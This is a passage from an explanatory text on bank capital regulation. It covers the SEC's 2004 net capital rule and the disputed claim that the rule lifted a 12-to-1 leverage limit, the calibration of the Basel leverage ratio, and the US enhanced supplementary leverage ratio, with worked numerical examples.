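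A European Union directive of December 2002 gave them another reason. It required financial groups operating in the EU to have a supervisor for the whole group, and no US agency supervised the five investment banks at the parent-company level. The SEC (2004) noted in a companion rule that the firms feared the EU would demand extra capital or make them set up a separate European holding company.

The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) took effect that August. It let a broker-dealer replace the fixed haircuts with its own models if its parent company agreed to SEC supervision. The SEC called groups under this supervision consolidated supervised entities, and the arrangement became known as the CSE programme.

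For most securities, the new deduction was based on value-at-risk, defined here as the loss a firm should exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. The firm multiplied this figure by at least three. The SEC expected deductions to fall by about 40% on average, or $13 billion in total for the 11 broker-dealers it thought would apply.

A made-up broker-dealer shows what such a cut allows. The figures are in billions of dollars.

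| | Fixed haircuts | Own models | Own models, after the parent withdraws 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net worth | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| Less illiquid assets | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Tentative net capital | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Less haircuts | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Net capital | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The firm ends with the same net capital it started with, but its parent has $1.2 billion to use elsewhere. The SEC listed this freedom to move capital to more profitable affiliates among the benefits of the change, but valued it at only $26 million a year for all 11 firms. It estimated that the five investment banks would save $40 million a year by not needing a European holding company, which suggests that avoiding this requirement mattered at least as much to them as the lower haircuts.

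As safeguards, the SEC required a participating broker-dealer to have at least $500 million of net capital and $1 billion of tentative net capital, the amount before haircuts. If its tentative net capital fell below $5 billion, it had to tell the SEC the same day, and the SEC could restrict its business or make it return to fixed haircuts. SEC staff told the GAO that this made $5 billion the minimum in practice, although the SEC could exempt a firm from the requirement.

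The SEC based the $5 billion figure on its staff's experience and on the capital that likely applicants already held. It did not estimate how much a firm would need to survive a particular shock. A fixed sum is also a weak limit on leverage, because it doesn't rise as the firm grows.

The parent company had to calculate its capital every month under the international Basel standards for banks, manage risk across the group and let SEC examiners inspect its records. The SEC expected it to keep capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets, plus a pool of cash and other liquid assets.

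### How the 12-to-1 story spread

The story seems to have begun with Lee Pickard, who helped draft the original rule and ran the SEC division responsible for it from 1973 to 1977. In 2008 he wrote that the old rule had limited a broker-dealer's debts to about 12 times its net capital, though firms had operated well below that. He argued that Bear Stearns and others could not have borrowed so much under the old haircuts and debt limit without substantially increasing their capital.

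In October 2008 the New York Times published an article on the change, which This Modern World summarised as letting the five banks raise their leverage from 12 to 1 to as much as 40 to 1. Others gave different figures. The investment banker William Hambrecht (2011) wrote that the SEC had let firms go from 12 or 13 times their equity to 30 times, and dated the change to 2002. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Andrew Lo reviews 21 books on the financial crisis* (2011), gave the story's figures as 12 and 33 and called it a myth. The law professor John Coffee (2009) gave no ratio but told the Senate that the SEC had effectively abandoned the rule and let the firms set their own leverage limits.

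Erik Sirri, who ran the same division from 2006 to 2009, replied in an April 2009 speech that the SEC "did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004". He explained that the rule involves two calculations, one of the capital a firm needs and one of the capital it has. The SEC had mainly changed the second and left alone the first, which includes the 12-to-1 restriction.

The economist Andrew Lo took up this reply in *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (2012), his review of 21 books. He used the story as an example of an error that prominent economists and legal scholars had repeated as fact, and pointed out that leverage had been as high in 1998 as in 2007.

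The figures of 12 and 30 measure different things. The first compares a broker-dealer's debts with its net capital, and the second compares the assets of a whole investment bank with its equity. The firm in the table above has $10 billion of net worth but only $4 billion of net capital under the fixed haircuts. If a 12-to-1 limit had applied to all its debts, it could have owed at most $48 billion and held $58 billion of assets. Its leverage multiple would then have been about 6, far below that of any large investment bank.

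### Leverage before and after the change

The GAO calculated year-end leverage multiples from the annual reports of four of the five firms, leaving out Bear Stearns. The last column is a simple average of the four.

| Year | Goldman Sachs | Morgan Stanley | Lehman Brothers | Merrill Lynch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 34.5 | 22.5 | 28.4 | 30.9 | 29.1 |
| 1999 | 24.7 | 21.6 | 30.6 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
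| 2000 | 17.5 | 22.1 | 28.9 | 22.2 | 22.7 |
| 2001 | 17.1 | 23.3 | 29.3 | 21.8 | 22.9 |
| 2002 | 18.7 | 24.2 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 22.9 |
| 2003 | 18.7 | 24.2 | 23.7 | 17.2 | 21.0 |
| 2004 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 23.6 |
| 2005 | 25.2 | 30.8 | 24.4 | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 2006 | 23.4 | 31.7 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 25.7 |
| 2007 | 26.2 | 33.4 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 30.6 |

The lowest leverage multiple in the ten years was 17.1, so none of these firms can have started from 12. Goldman's multiple halved between 1998 and 2001 while the rule stayed the same, so something other than the rule must have caused the drop.

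The GAO observed that three of the four firms were more leveraged in 1998 than in 2006, the last year before the crisis. But by the end of 2007, only Goldman was less leveraged than in 1998, and Morgan Stanley was far more leveraged than in any earlier year. James Kwak (2012), in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, adds that 1998 is a poor standard of safety because the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed that year.

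The timing of the rise in leverage only weakly supports the rule's critics. Average leverage rose every year from 2004, but the firms began to join the programme only in 2005. Merrill's leverage multiple was slightly lower in 2006 than in 2004, then jumped by ten points in 2007. Some of that jump may reflect mortgage losses rather than new borrowing.

SEC staff told the GAO that the broker-dealers had generally not used their lower haircuts to take larger positions. They said most of the leverage came from lending to customers and other short-term lending against collateral, which exposed the firms to little market risk. An official from one of the firms attributed its higher leverage to market conditions and business opportunities. Both the staff and the firms had reasons to play down the rule's effect, but the SEC had also noted in 2004, before anyone blamed the rule for the financial crisis,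 that broker-dealers usually held more capital than it required. If a firm already holds more capital than required, lowering the requirement may not change what it does.

The change could still have had a smaller effect. All five firms joined, so the figures include no similar firm that kept the fixed haircuts for comparison. Kwak, who had criticised the change in a book on the crisis, concludes that it may well have raised leverage but "perhaps not that much".

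### What the SEC did loosen

Sirri's reply was accurate about the debt test, but regulators also loosen a capital requirement when they let firms count more of what they have as capital. Kwak makes this point against Lo and finds little wrong with Pickard's original statement, except perhaps the word "substantially". Pickard had complained about both the haircuts and the debt limit. Most people who repeated the story mentioned only the debt limit, which had not changed.

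One of the more important changes concerned securities with no ready market, whose full value the old rule deducted from a firm's capital. The SEC first proposed to keep this 100% deduction unless it specifically approved a firm's model. Firms objected, and the final rule dropped this general restriction, so approved models could cover these securities like any others. If a model estimated that a $100 million holding could lose $3 million in ten days, the deduction would be three times that loss, or $9 million, instead of the full $100 million. The same capital could then support a holding 11 times as large, unless the SEC added a charge for risks the model left out.

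The SEC acknowledged that counting these securities and unsecured claims would "reduce the liquidity standards" of the rule. It also loosened its proposal by dropping a plan to phase in the models over at least 18 months and by raising the threshold for an extra charge on unsecured exposures from 15% to 50% of tentative net capital. Of the 20 letters it received on the proposal, only one questioned using models to lower capital requirements.

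An article in American Banker argues that the old haircuts would probably have limited Lehman's and Bear Stearns's large mortgage positions, many of which became impossible to sell. This is more plausible than the story about a 12-to-1 cap, because the haircuts did fall. But the net capital rule never covered the firms' other subsidiaries, so the firms might have held the same securities there. Settling the question would require knowing which subsidiary held which securities and what deduction each would have faced under the old rule, which can't be worked out from the groups' total leverage.

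The models also needed only one year of past prices, though the firm had to take market stress into account. In a long calm period, such a model can underestimate risk while it is building, as happened to the bank in Aymanns and Farmer's simulation. The SEC's multiplier of three did not remove this weakness. The GAO found that before the crisis, many financial institutions had used models in ways that significantly underestimated some of their risks. The parent companies' 10% capital ratio was not an independent check, because it depended on risk weights, which banks had also learned to exploit.

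### Supervision that firms could leave

In return for allowing lower haircuts, the SEC was supposed to gain a view of each firm's whole corporate group. Its staff met the firms' risk managers every month and received the firms' capital figures. According to the GAO, staff reviews led four of the firms to change their capital calculations. But the SEC did not rate the firms' risk management or use a detailed risk assessment to decide what to examine.

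The SEC also could not make a firm raise capital. Its staff asked Bear Stearns whether it was thinking of doing so but did not press the firm. In March 2008 Bear Stearns's lenders stopped renewing their loans, even those secured by good collateral, and the firm had to be rescued within days. SEC staff had considered its collateralised borrowing low in market risk, but that borrowing had left the firm dependent on lenders who could leave overnight. The required stress tests had covered the loss of unsecured short-term borrowing. Sirri told the Senate a year later that supervisors had not expected a run on a well-capitalised firm with good assets, as ThinkAdvisor (2009) reported. He had come to think that no pool of liquid assets at a parent company could withstand such a run.

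The SEC Office of Inspector General published *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) on 25 September. According to the GAO's summary, the report found that the programme had failed to oversee the firms effectively, partly because it had no effective way to make sure they held enough capital. Sirri's division rejected the report's analysis and main findings as fundamentally flawed. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme on 26 September. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said that "voluntary regulation does not work", because firms that could withdraw whenever they liked had less reason to take their supervisor seriously.

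By then no independent investment banks were left to supervise, as SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* points out. The Federal Reserve took over supervision of the parent companies that had become banks or joined them. The SEC kept the model-based haircuts, and several bank-owned broker-dealers were still using them in 2009.

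## The Basel leverage ratio and the problem of setting its level

Commercial banks in most countries measured their capital under the same Basel standards that the SEC applied to the investment banks' parent companies. In the crisis of 2007–2009, many of them turned out to have far less capital relative to their debts than their reported ratios suggested. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the standards, decided to add a leverage ratio, a capital requirement that ignores risk weights. It began testing the ratio at 3%. Economists have since argued for levels from 4% to 30%, which would allow leverage multiples from 25 down to about 3. Much of their disagreement comes from quantities that nobody can measure well.

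### How risk weights hid the leverage

The first Basel standard, of 1988, weighted assets from 0 to 100% according to their perceived risk. The second, published in 2004, let banks estimate risk with their own models once a supervisor had validated them. *Leverage and Risk Weighted Capital Requirements* (Gambacorta and Karmakar, 2016) describes how these risk estimates fall in a boom, when few borrowers default and low interest rates raise the value of collateral, just as banks are lending more and relaxing their standards.

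Suppose a bank has 8.5 of capital and must hold capital equal to at least 8.5% of its risk-weighted assets. It can then have 100 of risk-weighted assets, which is 200 of actual assets if the average risk weight is 50%. If the average weight falls to 40%, it can have 250 of actual assets. Its leverage multiple rises from about 24 to 29, while its risk-weighted ratio stays at 8.5%.

The British mortgage lender Northern Rock announced a higher dividend in July 2007, after its supervisor approved its risk models and so reduced the capital it had to hold. By September, depositors were queuing to withdraw their money. The bank had run short of funding, so more capital might not have saved it, but its risk-weighted capital ratio had not indicated that it was in danger.

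Banks can also push the weights down deliberately. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that moved to their own risk models from 2007. Loans made under the new approach had lower risk weights than those made under the old one, but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had told their supervisors.

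The United States introduced an unweighted ratio in 1981 after several bank failures, and Canada introduced one in 1982 after its banks had rapidly increased their leverage. Switzerland announced one for its large banks in 2009. The Basel Committee then made the ratio an international standard and kept the risk-weighted requirement alongside it.

### What the ratio counts

The numerator is Tier 1 capital, which is mostly common equity. The rest consists of instruments that absorb losses in a similar way, such as bonds that convert into shares when a bank gets into trouble.

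The denominator is the exposure measure, which is broader than the assets on a bank's balance sheet. Fender and Lewrick (2015), in *Calibrating the leverage ratio*, list its four parts:

- Assets on the balance sheet, such as loans.
- Derivatives, at what it would cost to replace them today plus an allowance for how much that cost could grow.
- Loans secured by securities, with only limited scope to subtract what the bank owes a counterparty from what the counterparty owes the bank.
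- Commitments off the balance sheet, such as standby letters of credit, in which the bank promises to pay if its customer does not.

Without the last item, a bank could replace a loan with a guarantee of another lender's loan and report a lower exposure while bearing much the same risk of default.

Two hypothetical banks show how the leverage ratio works with the risk-weighted requirement, which was 8.5% in 2015, including a standard buffer. Each bank has an exposure of 1,000. Bank A mostly makes home loans, with an average risk weight of 25%, and Bank B lends to businesses, with an average risk weight of 60%.

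| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 250 | 600 |
| Capital needed at 8.5% of risk-weighted assets | 21.25 | 51 |
| Capital needed at a 3% leverage ratio | 30 | 30 |
| Binding requirement | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted |
| Highest leverage multiple | 33 | 20 |

Under the risk-weighted rule alone, Bank A could reach a multiple of 47. The leverage ratio does not affect Bank B unless its average risk weight falls a long way. A bank needs the same capital under both requirements when its average risk weight is 3 divided by 8.5, or about 35%. Raising the leverage ratio to 4.5% would raise this threshold to 53%, so the leverage ratio would bind many more banks.

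### Matching the two requirements

Fender and Lewrick, economists at the BIS, used this relationship to work out how high to set the minimum leverage ratio. A bank's leverage ratio equals its risk-weighted capital ratio multiplied by its average risk weight. If banks hold capital equal to 8.5% of risk-weighted assets and their average risk weight over a full cycle of boom and bust is 50%, the matching leverage ratio is 4.25%. A minimum set at that level would bind in booms, when risk weights are below their long-run average, and the risk-weighted requirement would bind in downturns.

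They applied this to more than 100 banks from 14 advanced economies, mainly between 1995 and 2012. The matching ratio was about 4% to 5%, with regional medians ranging from 3.7% for European countries outside the euro area to 5.0% for Asia and the Pacific. The latest figures were close to the lowest of the period because average risk weights had been falling. A regulator who used only recent data would have set a lower minimum because banks had already moved towards assets with low risk weights.

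They also counted how many banks each level would have affected. The leverage ratio is supposed to be a backstop, so they reasoned that it should be the binding requirement for at most half of banks on average.

| Minimum leverage ratio | Share of cases in which it would have been binding |
|---|---|
| 3% | Under 15% |
| 4% | About 30% |
| 4.5% | About 45% |

These shares are probably too high for banks that know about the rule, since most banks in the sample had no leverage ratio to meet. At the end of 2014, a 3% minimum would have bound only about 5% of the banks the Basel Committee monitored.

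The pair then looked at whether highly leveraged banks got into trouble more often. A bank with a leverage ratio of 3% had an estimated 3.8% chance of distress within two years, compared with less than 1.3% at a ratio of 5%. Raising the legal minimum from 3% to 5% had a smaller estimated effect, reducing the chance of distress from about 2% to 1.4%, since many banks were already above 5%. These estimates rest on a correlation between leverage and distress. Badly run banks may both borrow more and make worse loans, in which case forcing them to borrow less would help less than the estimates suggest.

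Fender and Lewrick concluded that there was considerable room to raise the minimum above 3%. But matching only shows which leverage ratio is consistent with a risk-weighted requirement of 8.5%, so if that requirement is too low, 4.25% is too low as well. The Basel Committee kept the minimum at 3% when it finalised the standard in 2017, and added a buffer for the largest global banks.

### Weighing crises against the cost of capital

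Cost-benefit studies try to find the right amount of capital directly. They estimate how much each extra point of capital reduces the yearly probability of a crisis and multiply that reduction by the cost of a crisis. They then compare the result with the output the economy loses if banks pass their higher funding costs on to borrowers.

Fender and Lewrick also compared costs and benefits, using estimates from a 2010 Basel Committee study. If banks met the new risk-weighted rules, the estimated chance of a systemic crisis was 1.6% a year. A leverage ratio of 5% would have required extra capital of about 3% of risk-weighted assets. Each percentage point of extra capital was estimated to reduce output by 0.12%, so the cost would be about 0.36% of output a year. If a crisis costs 63% of a year's GDP, the extra capital covers this cost if it cuts the yearly probability of a crisis by 0.57 percentage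 points, from 1.6% to about 1%. If a crisis costs 100% of a year's GDP, a cut of 0.36 points is enough. The estimated benefits exceeded the costs at every leverage ratio they considered.

David Miles, Jing Yang and Gilberto Marcheggiano reached a much higher figure in *Optimal Bank Capital* (2013). They used long historical records of national income to estimate how often an economy suffers a very large loss, and treated such losses as losses on banks' assets. Their best estimate of optimal capital for UK banks was about 20% of risk-weighted assets, as Gambacorta and Karmakar report. If risk weights average 50%, this equals a leverage ratio of 10%.

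For the Mercatus Center, James Barth and Stephen Miller used American data going back to 1892 to estimate how the probability of a banking crisis varies with banks' equity. They concluded that raising the leverage ratio from 4% to 15% would generally bring benefits at least as large as its costs. The long period is useful because it includes the 1890s, when American banks had far more equity than any large bank has today. But there was no Federal Reserve or federal deposit insurance then, so a given amount of equity may have done more or less to prevent a crisis than it would now.

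The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis based its 2016 plan to end "too big to fail" on bank losses in past crises in many countries. It proposed that banks with more than $250 billion of assets hold common equity of 23.5% of risk-weighted assets and meet a leverage ratio of 15%. The risk-weighted requirement would rise to as much as 38% for banks that the Treasury still considered a danger to the system. The plan also included a tax on borrowing by large nonbank financial firms, to keep leverage from moving to them.

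In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig went further still, calling for equity of 20% to 30% of total assets. They argue that more equity costs society very little, so there is no reason to economise on it, but they did not calculate an optimal level. Banks could reach the higher level without cutting lending by keeping their profits for some years instead of paying dividends.

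### Why the answers differ several-fold

Much of the disagreement is about the cost of equity. Shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders, partly because leverage makes their shares risky. More equity reduces that risk and should lower the return they demand, so a bank with more equity does not necessarily pay more for its funding.

A bank that funds itself with 4% equity, on which shareholders expect a 12% return, and 96% debt at 2% has an average funding cost of 2.4%. If it doubles its equity to 8% and shareholders still expect 12%, the average rises to 2.8%. But with half as much leverage, each share is about half as risky. If shareholders accept 7% in return for the lower risk, the extra equity leaves the average at 2.4%.

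The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that the second outcome follows if there are no taxes, bankruptcy costs or similar complications. In practice, debt is made cheaper for banks by tax deductions, which usually apply to interest, and by lenders who expect a government rescue and so charge less than the risk justifies. Admati and Hellwig point out that taxpayers bear the difference, so it is not a saving for society.

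The Basel Committee's study deliberately assumed that shareholders' required return never falls, so it probably overstated the cost of extra capital. Miles and his colleagues allowed the required return to fall and estimated that an extra percentage point of capital lowers output by only 0.02%. Their estimate of the effect on loan interest rates was about a sixteenth of one comparable estimate. The Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, put the cost of the whole Basel III package at about 0.7% of GDP a year for five years. Gambacorta and Karmakar attribute the size of this estimate mainly to its short horizon and its omission of long-run benefits.

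Estimates of the cost of a crisis vary almost as much. The 63% figure is the median of academic studies that used only pre-2007 data. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, estimated the cost of the crisis that followed at 90% to 350% of world GDP, and Laurence Ball put it at about 180% for the OECD countries. The main uncertainty is whether output ever returns to its pre-crisis path. If it doesn't, the loss recurs every year, and the total depends heavily on how the economist values losses decades from now.

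The calculation can settle little because its result varies so much between the extreme estimates. If each point of capital costs 0.12% and a crisis costs 63% of GDP, the 3 extra points must lower the yearly probability of a crisis by 0.57 percentage points to justify their cost. If each point costs 0.02% and a crisis costs 180%, a reduction of 0.03 percentage points is enough. Most countries have had only a few systemic crises in a century, so no data set can show whether a given amount of capital achieves the smaller reduction but not the larger one.

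Economists also make different assumptions about other protections. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of December 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee set a benchmark in 2015 of 14% of risk-weighted assets, lower than other estimates of the optimum and in many cases much lower. The committee was counting on close supervision and on new powers to wind up a failing bank without public money. Without these, its figure would have been "materially higher". In December 2025 it reduced the benchmark to 13%, again at the low end of academic estimates. Some commentators on the decision doubted that governments would use the wind-up powers, because several had intervened by other means in recent banking stress abroad.

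### Choosing a limit when nobody knows the danger point

Most of these studies assume that extra capital makes a crisis steadily less likely. The leverage simulations described earlier suggest a more abrupt change, with prices staying calm until funds reach their limits and then collapsing. If there is such a threshold, a regulator has to try to set the limit on the safe side of it without knowing where it is.

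An invented example shows how to think about this. Suppose a regulator believes that banks need a leverage ratio of some particular size to prevent a crisis, and that any lower ratio will eventually lead to one. The regulator's probabilities for this safe level are:

- 4%, with a probability of 40%
- 6%, with a probability of 30%
- 10%, with a probability of 15%
- 15%, with a probability of 10%
- 25%, with a probability of 5%

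Each percentage point of required capital costs 1 unit, whether or not the economy needed it. If the requirement is below the safe level, a crisis follows and costs a further 20, 40 or 100 units. The expected total cost is the cost of the capital plus the cost of a crisis multiplied by the probability that the requirement is too low.

| Requirement | Chance that it is too low | Expected cost, crisis of 20 | Expected cost, crisis of 40 | Expected cost, crisis of 100 |
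|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60% | 16 | 28 | 64 |
| 6% | 30% | **12** | 18 | 36 |
| 10% | 15% | 13 | **16** | 25 |
| 15% | 5% | 16 | 17 | **20** |
| 25% | 0% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In this example, 4% is the most likely safe level, but it is never the best requirement. If a crisis costs 40 units, the regulator should choose 10%, even though there is a 70% chance that 6% would have been enough. Raising the requirement from 6% to 10% costs 4 units and lowers the chance of a crisis by 15 percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by 6 units. Raising it further to 15% costs another 5 units and lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by only 4 units.

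Setting the requirement too low does much more harm than setting it too high. With a crisis cost of 40, a regulator who picks 15% instead of 10% loses 1 unit on average, while one who picks 4% loses 12. The best requirement also rises from 6% to 15% as the crisis cost goes from 20 to 100, a range well within economists' disagreement about that cost.

The least likely possibility matters most when crises are very costly. If a crisis costs 100 and there is a 5% chance that banks need 25% capital, the best requirement is 15%. Once that chance passes 10%, the best requirement jumps to 25%. A regulator with records of only a few crises can't tell a 5% chance from a 15% one.

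In another version of the problem, the damage grows in proportion to the size of the error. If each point of shortfall costs c and each point of excess costs k, the regulator should choose the level at which the probability of being too low is k/(k + c). When a shortfall is nine times as costly as an excess, this probability is 10%. The regulator then needs to estimate only one quantile of the distribution, but it lies in the tail, where there is least evidence.

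Both versions assume that the regulator chooses once. In practice it can revise the limit, but it is more likely to notice a limit that is too tight than one that is too loose. Borrowers and banks complain from the first day if the limit is too tight, while a loose one can look like a success for twenty years, and the calm may persuade the regulator to loosen it further. The example also leaves out borrowing that moves to firms the limit does not cover. If much of it moves, a tight limit costs more and prevents less, which favours a lower requirement or, as in the Minneapolis plan, a tax on that borrowing.

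### Simple rules and the reward for risk

The case for an unweighted ratio depends on how inaccurate actual risk weights are, since a regulator who knew the true risk of every asset would not need one. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros made this case in their 2012 speech *The Dog and the Frisbee*. The first Basel standard was 30 pages long and the third was 616. A large bank that had once sorted its assets into about seven risk categories might by then use more than 200,000, and it had to estimate most of the weights from data covering a short period.

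A complex model can fit past losses closely by picking up accidental patterns, and then predict new losses badly. David Aikman and colleagues tested this in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2014) and found that simple methods sometimes set capital requirements better than complex ones, particularly when data were scarce or extreme losses were common. Haldane and Madouros had also found that, among about 100 large banks at the end of 2006, the leverage ratio distinguished those that later failed better than the risk-weighted ratio did. This comparison covers one crisis, in which many of the worst losses came from assets with low risk weights. A crisis that began with openly risky loans might give a different result.

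A simple rule is also harder to manipulate, because a bank can't lower its exposure by adjusting a model. But if a government bond and a risky business loan require the same capital, a bank bound by the leverage ratio can raise its expected profit by selling the bond and making the loan. Bank A in the example above must hold 30 of capital, enough to support 353 of risk-weighted assets at 8.5%. Its risk-weighted assets total only 250, so it could add 103 by switching to riskier assets, without raising capital.

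In *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* (2017), Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang accept the objection but argue that the benefit of more capital outweighs the added risk. In their model, a bank forced to hold more capital chooses somewhat riskier assets, but its owners have more of their own money to lose, and the risk-weighted requirement limits how much risk it can take. In their data on EU banks, those with low leverage ratios raised their average risk weight by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than they otherwise would have, once they knew a leverage ratio requirement was coming. These banks' estimated probability of distress still fell significantly.

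For Bank A, a 2-point rise in the average weight adds 20 of risk-weighted assets, which would require 1.7 more capital. That is less than the 8.75 the leverage ratio adds to what the risk-weighted rule required. The reply depends on having both requirements, because with the leverage ratio alone, nothing would stop Bank A from going well past 353 of risk-weighted assets. It also relies on risk weights to measure the shift, so it would miss banks that moved into assets whose weights understated their risk.

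British experience since then suggests that banks adapt to the combination of risk-weighted and leverage requirements. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) explains that a bank bound by the risk-weighted requirement has a reason to buy assets with lower risk weights until both requirements bind equally. Average risk weights at UK banks have declined, partly because lending has become safer, but complex and opaque lending has also grown, including loans that finance firms outside the banking system. When the UK introduced its leverage ratio, the Bank expected risk-weighted requirements to bind most banks most of the time. By late 2025, the leverage ratio bound three of the seven major UK banks.

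A leverage ratio that starts to bind because risk weights have fallen isn't necessarily too strict. The lower weights may understate banks' risks, which is the problem the ratio is meant to guard against, or they may reflect banks becoming safer. The Bank's evidence suggests some of both.

### Booms, crises and recoveries

A minimum leverage ratio should be most useful in a boom, and there is fair evidence that it is tightest then. Gambacorta and Michael Brei studied international banks in 14 countries. When economic growth was one percentage point higher, the banks' leverage ratios fell by 0.05 percentage points, while their risk-weighted ratios did not react. The banks were expanding faster than their measured risk, so a fixed minimum would have come closer to binding.

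Gambacorta and Karmakar then added a leverage requirement to a model of an economy with banks, households and firms. The requirement constrained banks tightly in booms and loosely in busts, and its benefits appeared substantially larger than its costs. Banks in the model never default, so these benefits are mostly a steadier economy. The model cannot show whether the requirement achieves its main purpose of making crises rarer or milder.

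"Soft in a bust" is also a comparison with a risk-weighted requirement, which tightens as measured risk rises. A fixed leverage ratio does not tighten, but losses can still push a bank below it and force the bank to sell assets, unless it entered the bust with spare capital.

*Bank Capital Redux*, by Òscar Jordà, Björn Richter, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, uses bank balance sheets from 17 advanced economies between 1870 and 2013 to test whether countries whose banks have more capital have fewer financial crises. They did not. Rapid credit growth predicted crises much better than capital did, and the way banks funded their loans also had some predictive value. But when a crisis came, economies with better-capitalised banks recovered much faster.

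This finding challenges the cost-benefit studies, because most of the benefits they estimate come from making crises less likely. It isn't conclusive, because banks may have held more capital where depositors or regulators already saw danger, which would hide a protective effect. The study also measures the capital banks held, not the effect of requiring them to hold it. Still, it covers more crises than any of the calibration studies that use a single country's data. If it is right, capital does more to limit the damage from crises than to prevent them, and regulators should judge its level by how well banks can keep lending after large losses.

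### Levels in force in 2026

The European Union has required a leverage ratio of at least 3% since June 2021. Its largest global banks must hold an additional buffer equal to half their risk-weighted surcharge, and supervisors can add requirements for individual banks. In December 2025 a European Central Bank task force recommended simplifying this to the 3% minimum and a single buffer, which could be zero for smaller banks.

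The UK minimum is 3.25%. In 2016 the Bank of England excluded deposits that banks hold at the central bank from the UK measure, and it raised the minimum from 3% to compensate. The UK adds two buffers to this minimum, each equal to 35% of a corresponding risk-weighted buffer. The 35% is the same ratio of 3 to 8.5 that separates Bank A from Bank B. One buffer applies to banks whose failure would endanger the system. The other, which no other country has, is meant to rise and fall with risks in the economy.

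The rule applies only to banks above certain thresholds. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS22/25* (2025) raised the threshold for retail deposits, averaged over three years, from £50 billion to £75 billion. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA finalises policy on increasing retail deposits threshold*, the change took effect on 1 January 2026, and a separate £10 billion threshold for non-UK assets stayed the same.

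In July 2026 the Bank of England proposed to loosen the requirement. It would cut the minimum to 3%, abolish the buffer that varies with the economy, and raise the systemic buffer to 50% of its risk-weighted counterpart, in line with the Basel standard. A new buffer of 0.25% would apply to all covered banks, and the Bank could reduce it to zero in a crisis. For an invented bank that lends only in the UK and has a risk-weighted systemic buffer of 1%, the change looks like this:

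| | Current | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3.25% | 3.00% |
| General buffer | none | 0.25% |
| Systemic buffer | 0.35% | 0.50% |
| Buffer that varies with the economy | 0.70% | none |
| Total | 4.30% | 3.75% |

The average reduction for large UK banks would be much smaller, about 0.2 percentage points, partly because they also need capital to pass the Bank's stress tests. The Bank says part of the change corrects an unintended tightening. When it raised a risk-weighted buffer in 2019, it lowered another risk-weighted requirement to compensate but did not adjust the leverage ratio, which became stricter as a result.

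Replacing part of the minimum with a buffer that the Bank can release should make forced sales less likely, if the Bank acts in time and investors tolerate a lower ratio. During the Covid-19 pandemic, banks were reluctant to use buffers that regulators had not formally released.

The wider review of capital rules would lower binding requirements by about 0.5 percentage points of risk-weighted assets in normal conditions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026). The Bank estimates that this could support £175 billion of extra lending, though banks may pay the money to shareholders instead. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reported on 26 November that the Financial Policy Committee had warned that cutting requirements much further "would risk financial instability". The leverage changes were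 still a proposal then, and Saker-Clark (2026), in *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*, expected the consultation to end in 2027.

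## The US enhanced leverage ratio and its relaxation, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 American regulators required a leverage ratio of 5% for the country's largest banking groups and 6% for the insured banks inside them, well above the Basel minimum of 3%. Since 1 April 2026 the requirement has been between 3.5% and 4.25% for the groups and at most 4% for their insured banks. The regulators argued that the old requirement discouraged banks from holding safe assets, and it had become tighter over the years even though the percentages had not changed. It is much less clear that the cut had to be so large.

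### The 2014 standard

In a large American banking group, a holding company owns an insured deposit-taking bank, usually a broker-dealer that trades securities, and other businesses. The holding company must meet a capital requirement that covers the whole group, and the insured bank must also meet its own.

Three agencies write these rules: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. According to the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), the 2014 standard required a group to hold the 3% minimum plus a buffer of more than 2%. A group without the full buffer faced limits on dividends and bonuses, which tightened as the buffer shrank. An insured bank needed 6% to count as "well capitalized". The highest leverage multiple was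 therefore 20 for a group and just under 17 for its insured bank, compared with 33 under the Basel minimum.

The standard's full name is the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio. It supplements an older American ratio, which compares capital with the assets on the balance sheet and leaves out commitments such as guarantees. The older ratio still applies, and insured banks need a ratio of at least 5% to count as well capitalized.

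When the agencies proposed the enhanced standard in 2013, they said that a 3% minimum alone would have done little to slow the growth of leverage at the largest firms before the crisis. Basel III had also raised risk-weighted requirements substantially, and the agencies wanted the leverage requirement to keep pace.

### Early relief, and a deadline that held

In April 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, the Federal Reserve and the OCC proposed lowering the standard by replacing the fixed add-ons with half of each group's systemic surcharge, the extra risk-weighted capital it must hold because its failure would endanger the financial system. They estimated that this would reduce required capital by about $121 billion at the main insured banks, but by only about $400 million at the holding companies. The FDIC did not join the proposal, and the agencies never finalised it.

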